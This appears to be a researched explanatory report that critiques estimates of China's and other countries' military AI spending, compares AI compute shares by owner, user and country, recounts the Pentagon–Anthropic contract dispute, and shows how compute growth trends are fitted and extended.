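In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) collected 66,207 notices of all kinds from April to November 2020, including 18,354 public awards for equipment, from toilet seats to combat drones. They searched the awards for 14 terms, such as the Chinese words for "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", and found 523 contracts. They then removed 180 that had little to do with AI. The word for "learning", for example, had also picked up contracts for military education. The remaining 343 contracts made up 1.9 percent of the awards.

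About 35 percent of the AI contracts were for autonomous vehicles, 18 percent for intelligence and surveillance, and 11 percent for maintenance and logistics. Sorting them took a lot of judgment because many notices contain little more than a title. An AI research assistant agreed with the researchers' coding in only half the cases, and in 62 percent after the researchers reviewed the disagreements. CSET published the 343 notices, so other analysts can sort them differently.

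### How 343 contracts became $1.6 billion

Only 205 of the contracts had a price, and together they were worth $49 million. To get a national total, Fedasiuk and colleagues used China's official defense budget for 2021 and the share that went to equipment in 2017, the last year for which they had data:

$209 billion × 41% = $86 billion for equipment

$86 billion × 1.9% = $1.6 billion for AI

The weak point is that 1.9 percent is a share of the number of contracts, while the budget is an amount of money. A $1,300 alarm system counts as much as a warship. A correct calculation needs another factor:

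AI spending = equipment budget × AI share of contracts × (average AI contract ÷ average equipment contract)

The published estimate of $1.6 billion assumes that this last ratio is 1. AI contracts averaged about $240,000. If the average for all equipment, including ships and aircraft, were $2.4 million, the estimate would fall to $160 million. The ratio could also be above 1 if the PLA has large secret AI programs. Fedasiuk and colleagues call their figure a floor because they expect the most expensive projects to be secret and because the figure excludes research spending. Those are good reasons to think the contracts they found are incomplete, but actual spending could still be below $1.6 billion.

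The result also depends on whose contracts are included. The PLA's service branches awarded 3,726 of the equipment contracts, and 5 percent of those were for AI. Applying that share to the equipment budget gives $4.3 billion. The other buyers, many of them state-owned arms makers, had an AI share of 1.1 percent, which gives $0.9 billion. Purchases by arms makers are a doubtful measure of the military's spending, since the parts they buy may end up in weapons they sell to the PLA.

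A more cautious estimate covers only the public contracts. If the contracts without prices were worth as much on average as those with prices, all 343 would total $82 million over eight months, or about $120 million a year. More than nine-tenths of the $1.6 billion therefore comes from extrapolating to purchases the researchers could not see.

An endnote misprints the value of the 205 contracts as 3.5 billion yuan. Their value of $49 million was about 0.35 billion yuan at the time.

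### Newer awards and requests

The second study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), covers 2023 and 2024. It used a much longer list of keywords to find possible AI contracts. It then classified each contract twice, once with more keywords and once with the language model gpt-4.1-mini, and a person decided when the two results disagreed. Its broad definition includes data labeling and any hardware that may contain AI, but excludes medical systems.

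They found 2,857 award notices, of which 2,090 gave prices totaling $535.5 million. The study has no yearly estimate, but its numbers allow a rough one for public contracts:

$535.5 million × (2,857 ÷ 2,090) ÷ 2 years = $366 million a year

The adjustment for missing prices is probably a little too large, because research institutions, whose contracts were smaller than average, omitted prices more often than companies did. On the other hand, the dataset lacks some contracts from the first four months of 2023.

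The two studies collected and defined AI contracts differently, so the rise from $120 million to $366 million a year does not measure growth. It is safer to compare periods within the second dataset. Between May–December 2023 and the same months of 2024, the number of notices rose from 1,039 to 1,249, an increase of 20 percent (not 16 percent, as the study states), and their value rose by 12.5 percent.

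McFaul and colleagues also looked up the 338 organizations that had won at least two contracts, using company websites and business registers, and credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parents. Of these organizations, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. They won more contracts (764) than state-owned companies or research institutions did, but they won only $101 million, compared with $243 million for state-owned companies. A ranking by number of contracts would therefore exaggerate how much of the money goes to these newer suppliers. Some may also have state ties that they don't disclose.

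The latest study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), covers more than 9,000 requests from 2023 and 2024 instead of awards. The PLA was looking for software to help commanders make decisions, sensors to detect American ships and submarines, and tools to make and detect deepfakes. Most of the requests the researchers reviewed had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. The study shows what the PLA wants to try, but it doesn't give a spending total or show which projects succeeded.

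### What procurement notices miss

About a quarter of the notices in the 2021 study were marked confidential or secret, and the PLA may have signed other contracts without listing them. McFaul and colleagues note that a supplier that does well on a public contract can get access to later invitation-only contracts. If the PLA tests a system publicly and then orders it in bulk through an invitation-only contract, the public total will include the test but not the main purchase.

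Notices can also disappear. The requests in the 2026 study are no longer online, and the researchers did not cite individual documents because of their sensitivity, so outsiders cannot check it as they can the 2021 study. Removals also make trends unreliable. If the PLA publishes fewer notices, an analyst could mistake greater secrecy for lower spending.

Research is probably the largest gap. Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham (2024) put defense research outside China's official military budget at 250.5 billion yuan, or $34.8 billion. They do not give a share for AI, but even 5 percent would be $1.7 billion, more than the whole 2021 estimate. Civilian ministries and universities also pay for AI research that the PLA can use later without having to buy the results, so there may never be a procurement notice.

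### Why a percentage of China's military budget does not work

Even the total size of China's military budget is uncertain. According to Johns Hopkins APL (2025), SIPRI and the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a think tank in London, both estimate it from the top down. They start with the official budget, add items they think it leaves out, and use assumed factors to estimate much of the research spending.

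SIPRI's current method for estimating China's military spending comes from *A New Estimate of China's Military Expenditure* (Tian and Su, 2021). Tian and Su added spending on the coast guard, the paramilitary People's Armed Police, payments to former soldiers, extra military research and extra construction. These five items came to 448 billion yuan in 2019, or 27 percent of SIPRI's total of 1,660 billion yuan ($240 billion), according to Modern Diplomacy's *China's military modernization is a threat to global security* (2021). Tian and Su dropped arms imports and the earnings of military-owned businesses, which SIPRI had previously counted. They describe their estimate of the extra military research, the item most likely to include AI, as highly uncertain.

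Other organizations add different items. For 2024, the Lowy Institute lists estimates of $235 billion from IISS, $318 billion from SIPRI and $330 billion to $450 billion from the US Department of Defense. According to *China's Hidden Military Spending*, an opinion article in National Review, the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, estimated the total could have been as high as $711 billion in 2022.

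Multiplying these totals by 1.9 percent would give AI spending of $4.5 billion with the IISS figure and $8.6 billion with the top of the Department of Defense's range. The difference would come entirely from the estimates of total spending. Both results would also be wrong in principle, because the 1.9 percent came from equipment contracts, while these totals include salaries and pensions.

Estimating AI spending as a fixed percentage of the equipment budget can only show growth in that budget, not changes in the share spent on AI. China's official military budget for 2024 was $232 billion, and CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* puts the latest equipment share at 36.6 percent, for 2022. These figures give $85 billion for equipment and, at 1.9 percent, $1.6 billion for AI. That is the same as the estimate made from the 2021 budget, but actual AI spending may still have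 grown.

The equipment budget is also disputed. In December 2026, CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* reported that the Long Term Strategy Group, a defense consultancy, put Chinese military procurement in 2024 at an estimated $158 billion, almost twice the official figure. Applying 1.9 percent to that estimate would give $3 billion, again without any new information about AI.

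### Converting yuan into dollars

A yuan buys more in China than its dollar equivalent buys in the United States, because wages and many prices are lower in China. Fravel and colleagues convert the official budget of 1,670 billion yuan to $232 billion at the market exchange rate. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries, they get $321 billion, or 38 percent more.

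They convert military pensions at 3.38 yuan to the dollar and research at the market rate of 7.20. AI has no established rate, so an analyst has to consider what the money buys. Suppose the PLA spends 72 million yuan on an AI project, half on staff and half on imported chips. At the market rate, the project costs $10 million. If staff costs are converted at 3.38 and chips at 7.20, it is equivalent to $15.7 million of American spending, with $10.7 million for staff and $5 million for chips. The true figure is probably lower, because software engineers' pay may be closer to American levels than military pensions are.

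Fedasiuk and colleagues warn readers about differences in purchasing power but overstate them. They write that the yuan had more than four times the purchasing power of the dollar, but this figure appears to be a purchasing-power conversion rate of just over four yuan to the dollar. The market rate was about 6.9, so money went roughly 1.7 times as far in China. Multiplying their estimate by four would greatly overstate China's spending.

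Market exchange rates are better for estimating how many foreign chips a military could buy, while purchasing power parity is better for comparing how much work it can pay for at home. Either can be reasonable, but an analyst should use the same one for China and Europe.

### What other governments publish

Outside the United States and China, most public figures cover one agency or project. France's armed forces ministry said in 2024 that its new AI agency, AMIAD, would have about €300 million a year. India's defense ministry has set aside 1 billion rupees a year, about $12 million, for its Defence AI Project Agency. These amounts equal roughly 0.5 percent of France's military spending and 0.01 percent of India's. Both countries can also buy AI through ordinary weapons programs, so these percentages don't show how much AI each military uses for its size.

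In 2025 the British government announced more than £1 billion for a "Digital Targeting Web" that will connect sensors, commanders and weapons. AI is only part of the system, and the money covers several years, so it is not a yearly AI budget.

The European Defence Fund, through which the EU pays for joint military research and development, has more than €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. AI is one of many fields it supports, and is also part of projects on drones, ships and sensors. NATO's members have set up a €1 billion venture capital fund that invests in AI companies, among others. Both totals include money for things other than AI. Adding the EU fund's grants to national budgets could also count some projects twice, because governments often pay part of the cost.

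No reliable official or scholarly total exists for military AI spending in Germany, Israel, South Korea, Russia or Ukraine. SIPRI (2026) publishes their total military spending, but those totals cannot be converted into AI figures, for the same reasons that apply to China. Germany has moved some military spending outside its regular budget to get around limits on government debt, so an analyst who reads only the defense ministry's budget could miss purchases.

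Russia's military AI spending is the hardest to estimate. SIPRI estimates that about 79 percent of Russia's national defense budget was classified in 2025, up from 73 percent a year earlier. Analysts can count the drones that Russia uses in Ukraine, but they can't determine how much it pays for the software in them.

### Drones and wartime purchases

How an estimate treats drones can change a comparison more than the exchange rate does. Fedasiuk and colleagues counted drone contracts that mentioned words such as "unmanned" or "intelligent", and found it hard to tell remotely piloted aircraft from autonomous ones. Removing all 121 vehicle contracts would leave 222 contracts, or 1.2 percent of the awards, and cut the yearly estimate from $1.6 billion to about $1 billion.

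The same problem affects their conclusion that China's military AI spending was probably on par with US spending. They put China's spending at $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion, but the upper figure comes from an earlier estimate of research spending, so the two ends of the range measure different things. For the United States, they cite $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion for AI in 2020 and another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. The Chinese contracts include both categories, so the comparable US range is $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion, most of which is above the Chinese range.

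War makes budgets harder to compare because governments buy weapons quickly and other countries pay for some of them. SIPRI counts military aid as spending by the donor. If Germany buys drones for Ukraine, the cost counts toward Germany's total, although Ukrainian soldiers use them. An analyst who adds the value of all drones delivered to Ukraine to the donors' budgets will count the drones donated by governments twice. Drones paid for by private donations may not appear in any government's budget.

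The same rule affects Israel, which received $3.8 billion in American military aid in 2025. SIPRI counts AI systems bought with that money as American spending. In India, the conflict with Pakistan in May 2025 pushed spending on military aircraft 50 percent above the original budget, so an estimate based on that budget would have been far too low.

### Best available figures

The table gives AI figures where they exist. For the other countries, it gives SIPRI's figure for total military spending in 2025, only as a measure of the military's size.

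| Country or body | Best available figure | What it covers | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | About $366 million a year, 2023–2024 | Public AI contracts, adjusted for missing prices | Fair for public contracts; far too low for all military AI |
| China | $1.6 billion a year, from 2020 contracts | Estimated equipment purchases, including many drones | Order of magnitude at best, and out of date |
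| United Kingdom | More than £1 billion over several years | Digital Targeting Web, including parts that are not AI | Good as an announced amount; no yearly AI total |
| France | About €300 million a year | AMIAD, the military AI agency | Good for the agency's planned budget; leaves out AI in other programs |
| Germany | No AI figure; $114 billion in total | All military spending | Cannot support an AI estimate |
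| European Defence Fund | More than €7 billion, 2021–2027 | All joint research and development | Good for the fund; AI share unknown |
| NATO | €1 billion venture fund | Investments in AI and other technologies | Good for the fund's size; leaves out members' own purchases |
| Israel | No AI figure; $48.3 billion in total | Military spending, excluding American aid | Cannot support an AI estimate |
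| India | 1 billion rupees a year | Defence AI Project Agency | Good for the agency; probably a small part of the total |
| South Korea | No AI figure; $47.8 billion in total | All military spending | Cannot support an AI estimate |
| Russia | No AI figure; about $190 billion in total | Estimated military spending | Even the total is uncertain, and most of the defense budget is secret |
| Ukraine | No AI figure; about $84.1 billion in total | Estimated military spending, excluding donors' aid | Leaves out much of the equipment that its forces use |

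## Judging where AI capability is concentrated

At the end of 2025, five American companies owned 71 percent of the AI compute that Epoch AI tracks, but the five main American developers probably used less than half of the compute that was running. Chinese companies owned about 5 percent and may have used nearly three times that share. These figures measure hardware, which is only one of the things that make a company's models good or a military effective.

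### Shares by owner

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle raised their combined share of the world's AI compute from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. Google held the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, and most of that was its own TPUs. Meta held about 2.3 million, which leaves about a third of the total for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together. The next largest American owners were CoreWeave, with about 4 percent, and SpaceXAI, whose two Colossus sites in Memphis had about 3 percent.

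The 71 percent excludes smaller chip lines, which may make up as much as 10 percent of the world's AI compute. At 10 percent, the five companies' true share would be 64 percent (0.71 × 0.9) if they owned none of those chips and 74 percent if they owned all of them. The true share is closer to the higher figure, because the missing chips include Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA.

The increase since early 2024 is less certain than the level because it depends partly on Epoch AI's adjustments to older analyst estimates of who bought Nvidia's chips.

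Ownership matters most when compute is scarce. Hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and in such a tight market, owners decide which customers can expand. Anthropic gets most of its compute from Google and Amazon, and Google sells competing models. Long contracts limit this power, but they do not help a developer that needs more chips than it has reserved.

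### Shares by user

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers use for research, training and inference. The last column divides each median by 16 million H100e, the total in operation at the end of 2025, assuming chips take three months to install.

| Developer | H100e used, December 2025 (median) | 90 percent interval | Share of compute in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
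| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |
| Total | 6.1 million | | 38% |

If the errors in the five estimates are independent, the total lies between about 5.2 and 7.5 million H100e, or 33 to 47 percent. The assumed installation time matters just as much, because if chips take six months to install, only 12 million H100e were running and the five developers used 51 percent of them. "Well under half" is still the best estimate, but it depends on an installation time that nobody has measured for the whole industry.

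The hyperscalers own far more compute than these developers use because they have many other customers and uses for it. Google had about 4 million H100e in operation, on the three-month assumption, and DeepMind used about 40 percent of that. Google says about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud division, which serves outside customers and businesses that pay for Google's Gemini models. Google and Meta also run recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and ads that people see. By outside estimates from mid-2025, these systems used about half of Meta's AI compute. Much of the remaining compute probably goes to smaller developers, to companies that run models anyone can download, and to AI for images, biology and robotics.

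The table probably leaves out some of the chips that run the leading developers' models. When a business uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft supplies the compute and OpenAI does not control it. Epoch AI thinks including such services would add roughly 25 percent to the totals for both OpenAI and Anthropic. This would add about 730,000 H100e and raise the five developers' share from 38 to 43 percent.

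OpenAI's figure is the best supported, because the company disclosed how much power its data centers have. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW, 74 percent of OpenAI's 1.9 GW. According to press reports, Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was only a little over 40 percent of OpenAI's, which suggests a larger gap. Both figures can be right if Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year, because the bill covers all twelve months and the capacity figure is for the last day. Epoch AI's median estimates put Anthropic at 68 percent of OpenAI.

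The order has probably changed since then. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. Counting Colossus 1 alone under Anthropic instead of SpaceXAI would cut SpaceXAI to about 315,000 H100e and raise Anthropic to about 1.49 million, just below DeepMind. An analyst who used the December 2025 ranking a year later would miss this change and all the compute the developers had added since.

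### Shares by country

The United States is far ahead by every measure, but China's share varies by a factor of almost three.

| Measure | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute that the country's companies own | End of 2025 | At least 78% | Just over 5% |
| Compute located in the country | End of 2025 | 72% | About 9% |
| Compute that the country's companies use | End of 2025 | No estimate | About 14% (9–24%) |
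| Performance of known GPU clusters in the country | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |

The American ownership figure covers the five hyperscalers plus CoreWeave and SpaceXAI. The Chinese ownership figure, from Epoch AI, excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It is lower than the share of any of the largest American hyperscalers, and it has fallen over time. The 9 and 14 percent are ChinaTalk's estimates of 1.8 million H100e inside China and 2.8 million including foreign rentals, each divided by the world total of 20 million. The range for Chinese use is wide mostly because the amounts of smuggling and rental are uncertain.

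Of these figures, 14 percent is the best measure of what Chinese developers can train with, although some of the chips they rent abroad may be less useful for training. The 9 percent figure is better for judging what Beijing could still use if foreign clouds cut off Chinese customers.

The cluster data, also from Epoch AI, are older and less complete. They come from the dataset of announced supercomputers, which omits almost all of Google's TPUs and so makes other countries' shares look bigger. The difference between China's 15 percent share in May 2025 and its 5 percent share at the end of the year is therefore not evidence that China fell behind over that period.

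China's official totals allow a rough update for 2026. They convert to 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 8 percent of the world total, and 2.6 million at the end of September 2026. If by then buyers worldwide had acquired 70 percent of the 25 million H100e expected for the year, the world had about 37.5 million and China's share was 7 percent. The one-point drop is too small to mean much, because the Chinese figure counts installed equipment and the world figure counts chips sold. But it suggests that growth of 146 percent a year was only about enough for China to maintain its share.

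Outside these two countries, few developers train large models. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the estimated training compute of the models in an Epoch AI database and finds that the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it as of August 2026. If a model has developers in several countries, the calculation divides its compute among those countries. The calculation covers only models that Epoch AI considers notable and whose training compute Epoch AI can estimate, so it may miss developers that disclose little.

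Counting buildings is much less informative. Stanford HAI puts the number of American data centers at 5,427, while Denford and colleagues cite 4,011. Both counts give a small server building the same weight as Stargate Abilene. Yet the 99 sites in Epoch AI's hub hold an estimated 46 percent of the world's deployed AI compute.

Manufacturing is more concentrated than ownership. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip, including those that Nvidia, Google and Amazon design. The American lead in the table therefore depends on factories in Taiwan, which the United States does not control. Counts by owner, user or location don't show this dependence, because they assign chips to countries only after TSMC has made them.

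### Military and commercial scale

The US Department of Defense requested $46 billion in fiscal 2027 funding for AI infrastructure, which gives an idea of how military computing compares with commercial computing. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, that would pay for about 1.21 GW.

Epoch AI estimates that Stargate Abilene has 1,019,000 H100e and 824 MW of IT power, or 1,237 H100e per megawatt. At that ratio, the department would get

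1,210 MW × 1,237 H100e per MW = 1.5 million H100e

The comparisons above of Abilene with CoreWeave and with Huawei's Horinger site used a lower ratio of 864 H100e per megawatt, which is based on Abilene's total power of 1,180 MW. Using that ratio here would give only about 1 million H100e. The power figures for CoreWeave and Horinger are reported or estimated IT power, so the right ratio for those comparisons is also 1,237, which is based on Abilene's IT power. Abilene then has 2.6 times as much compute per megawatt as Horinger, a larger gap than the lower ratio gives, and the CoreWeave power check no longer shows a shortfall.

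The 1.5 million is an upper bound for hardware like Abilene's, because it is what the money would buy if all of it were spent on chips and buildings at commercial prices. The plan also includes services, and secure buildings for classified work are likely to cost more. The commercial price is also uncertain, and the $44 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI used in 2025 would lower the result to 1.3 million. Later chips will do more computing per dollar, so a system completed in 2028 could exceed 1.5 million, but commercial fleets will also have grown by then.

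Congress had not funded the request by early December 2026, so the calculation describes what the department wanted and should not appear in a table of existing compute.

Even the full request would be modest by commercial standards. It would buy 1,210 MW, slightly less than the IT power of one site, Colossus 2, which had 1,246 MW in Epoch AI's latest data, up from 946 MW in November. The request would pay for about 3 percent of the compute the world is likely to own at the end of 2026. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent $46 billion every 20 days in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI used slightly more than 1.5 million H100e at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's internal forecast for its 2027 capacity is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, roughly ten times what the request would buy.

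Past military spending was smaller still. Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) counts at least $75 billion for AI-driven programs since 2016, including up to $9 billion for data centers and computing. Amazon's capex exceeded that total in the third quarter of 2026 alone, although it includes warehouses. The Brennan Center's total is about nine times the $8.1 billion in obligations that the three Brookings studies found over nearly the same years. The Brennan Center probably counts whole programs in which AI is one component, while the Brookings studies count only contracts that mention AI.

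### What the military gets from commercial developers

The American military can use the best models without owning a large share of the world's compute, because it buys access to them. In July 2025 the Defense Department's AI office, CDAO, announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceXAI), each worth up to $200 million, as part of what it called a "commercial-first approach" (CDAO 2025). Together they are worth at most $800 million, less than 2 percent of what OpenAI alone planned to spend on compute in 2026. A military budget therefore shows very little of the spending that produced the models the military uses.

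Anthropic's Claude became part of the military's Maven Smart System. According to the Brennan Center, the military reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 attack on Venezuela and later in the war with Iran. Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The department insisted on being able to use the software for all lawful purposes.

The talks failed, and on February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation that lets the government exclude a company from defense contracts. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department canceled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. The department also required Anthropic to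 keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which suggests the department could not do without the model right away.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two different laws, and the courts disagreed.

- In California, District Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government in August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record behind the government's actions "slim".
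- In Washington, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on September 25. As ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports, the majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge wrote that the law does not cover a contractor that is open about its restrictions.

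The California ruling was still in effect after the Washington decision. On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects them to agree, because the full court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing would not guarantee that Anthropic wins.

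The department replaced Claude with other companies' models. On May 1 it announced agreements to put the technology of eight companies on its classified networks. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Early reports, such as Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026), omit Oracle. According to Warren's letter, the department has released no meaningful information about safeguards in the contracts, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the eight obtained limits like those Anthropic wanted.

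Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, estimated that about 90 percent of its classified AI work had moved from Anthropic to other models by September, and said the department expected to finish that month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". He also said that soldiers using Maven preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, but he was a party to the dispute and gave no measurements.

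So the department needed about seven months to replace one developer. All the replacements came from other companies, so the military still depends on commercial developers as a group. Four of the eight companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle) own about 60 percent of the world's AI compute. If several suppliers insisted on the same restrictions, the department would have far fewer alternatives than it had in 2026. Its planned data centers would not solve the problem unless it also had a model of similar quality to run on them.

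### Does more compute mean more capability?

A developer with more compute can train a larger model on more data, and can test more ideas before it starts. The number of operations needed to train a typical language model is roughly

training operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Developers have found that models make fewer errors in predicting text as the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens grows. The compute behind the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, about as fast as OpenAI's fleet, and models have improved greatly over the same period. But training methods and data also improved, so the trend does not show how much of the progress came from compute.

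Comparing developers at one date avoids some of that problem. In May 2026 Epoch AI judged OpenAI and Anthropic to be the top two in agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps. At the end of 2025, OpenAI ranked first in compute, DeepMind second and Anthropic third. DeepMind was behind both in coding, and Meta was still trying to catch up although it had 84 percent as much compute as Anthropic.

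Compute therefore helps to explain which companies are in the leading group, but it is a poor guide to their ranking within it. The evidence for the first claim is weaker than it looks, because Epoch AI chose five developers it already believed had the most compute. It plans to add developers that have competitive models but fewer chips, such as the leading Chinese ones, which would provide a better test.

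One objection is that better methods can replace compute. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches SpaceXAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, and attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of the training data. But under the formula, compute also depends on the amount of training text, and a developer can train a small model on far more of it, so 90 times fewer parameters does not mean 90 times less compute. If Grok 4, like many large models, uses only some of its parameters for each token, the gap in compute is smaller still. Similar results on several benchmarks also don't show how the two models compare on long or unusual tasks.

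Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Large developers benefit too, because they can apply the same methods with more chips. Efficiency gains therefore give many more developers access to capabilities that were once the best, but the lead at the frontier may not shrink.

A developer can also copy a stronger model by asking it millions of questions and training its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. This saves much of the experimenting that the stronger model's developer paid for. But someone has to build the stronger model first, and its developer can try to block customers who seem to be copying it. The copier also needs its own chips to serve users. Distillation is therefore a good reason to expect followers to stay close behind, but less of a reason to think they will take the lead.

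Comparing developers by total compute can also mislead, because two with equal compute could put very different amounts into their next model, depending on how many users they have. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, the final runs took less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute.

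Whether this is a weakness depends on what capability means. Compute used to serve users doesn't directly improve a model, but it determines how many copies of the model can work at once. A company that wants a million AI agents needs those chips as much as it needs a good model. Companies can also move chips from one use to another, as Meta appears to have done when it made frontier AI a priority in late 2025. Chips that rank content add less to capability, unless their owner is willing to give up some of the advertising revenue they bring in.

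### Why Chinese models are only months behind

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the best of them are only months behind the leading American models. At first sight, that is hard to reconcile with China's small share of the world's compute. Part of the answer is that a large gap in compute can correspond to a short delay when compute grows fast:

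delay in years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

OpenAI had 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. Suppose a Chinese developer had 386,000 at the end of 2025, about a seventh of ChinaTalk's total for all Chinese companies. It would have less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute but be only one year behind in hardware. It could also use research published since 2024 and learn from stronger models, so its own models could be less than a year behind. Compute could therefore be very important even if Chinese models trail by only months.

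The same formula implies that the delay would grow if the buildout slowed. A tenfold gap in compute corresponds to a delay of 1.7 years if compute grows fourfold a year, but 3.3 years if it grows twofold. The formula assumes that both sides grow at the same rate and differ only in compute, so it is better for judging whether a claim is plausible than for predicting a date.

Open-weight models also let organizations use AI that they could not have trained themselves. A bank in Brazil can run a Chinese model on American chips without involving developers from either country. Shares of training compute therefore overstate how concentrated AI capability is for anyone who finds a model a few months old good enough. Serving such a model to hundreds of millions of people still takes a great many chips, and China's smaller stock limits its ability to do this.

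### Why military results can differ

Access to a good model does not guarantee that a military can use it well. One American official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing connections on GenAI.mil, the military's platform for unclassified work, where users could not build agents or connect a model to their email. Another official at the same conference used AI for almost everything, so a twelvefold difference may be far from typical. But the platform's models came from leading developers, and buying more chips would not have added the missing connections.

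Data matter as well, because armies need images of the places and conditions in which they will fight, and commercial developers rarely have them. In 2024 Maven reportedly identified tanks correctly about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent in snow, according to the Brennan Center. AI has improved a lot since then, so these numbers are a poor guide to Maven's accuracy in 2026, but the drop in snow still illustrates this lasting problem.

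Results also depend on doctrine, the rules and habits that govern how a force fights. Media investigations of the war in Gaza found that Israeli analysts did not check AI-recommended targets well enough, partly because they were under pressure to approve them quickly. A more accurate model would have made fewer mistakes, but it could also have led the analysts to check even less.

More compute can help with some of this by letting a military analyze more images, run more simulations and adapt a commercial model to its own data. Good doctrine alone cannot make up for a lack of access to strong models. But data center compute is a worse measure of military capability than of commercial capability. Small drones have transformed the war in Ukraine, and none of the H100e totals include the processors they carry.

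## Using the estimates in forecasts and checking the results

Most forecasters of AI compute start by fitting a growth rate to past figures and extending it. They then look for anything that could slow growth, such as a shortage of chips, power or money, or failure to get a permit. The forecast should be a range, and someone should later compare it with what happened.

### Fitting a growth rate

AI compute tends to multiply by a similar factor each year, so forecasters fit a straight line to its logarithm:

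ln(compute) = a + b × years

The yearly growth factor is e^b and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ b. In June 2026 Epoch AI applied these formulas to the record for the most compute at a single site, which had risen from 80,000 H100e at a Google site in August 2024 to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus site in May 2026. The slope b was about 1.19, so the record grew 3.3-fold a year and doubled every 0.58 years, or seven months.

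That rate comes from about ten records, each an estimate. Epoch AI repeated the fit 1,000 times, adding random errors to the sizes and opening dates, and 90 percent of the growth rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. A forecast two years ahead would be almost five times as large at the higher rate as at the lower one.

The estimated growth rate also depends on the period covered. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, whose data go back to 2019, found that the leading system's performance doubled every nine months, or grew 2.5-fold a year. Two years of growth at that rate multiplies compute by 6, compared with 11 at the newer rate. For power, Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* gives a doubling time of 13 months since 2019, while Epoch AI found a doubling time of ten months since mid-2024. Growth rates from a short, recent period reflect current conditions better, but a single large site can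 change them.

Similar doubling times can also describe different quantities. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) measures the world's total stock since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) measures the chips sold each quarter since 2024, which is the better basis for a sales forecast. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) mentions signs that sales growth has slowed further, but the change is not statistically significant and may be a lull between chip generations.

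### Extending the record by a year

Epoch AI's fitted line stood at about 820,000 H100e in mid-June 2026. A year later it reaches

820,000 × 3.3 = 2.7 million H100e

with a 90 percent prediction interval of roughly 1.9 to 3.7 million.

Power that doubles every ten months grows 2^(12/10) = 2.3-fold a year. Colossus 2 held the record in late November 2026 with 1,246 MW of IT power, so the trend gives about 2,900 MW for November 2027. That may be a little high, because the record jumps when a site expands and then stays flat for months. Starting from the previous record of 1,037 MW gives 2,400 MW.

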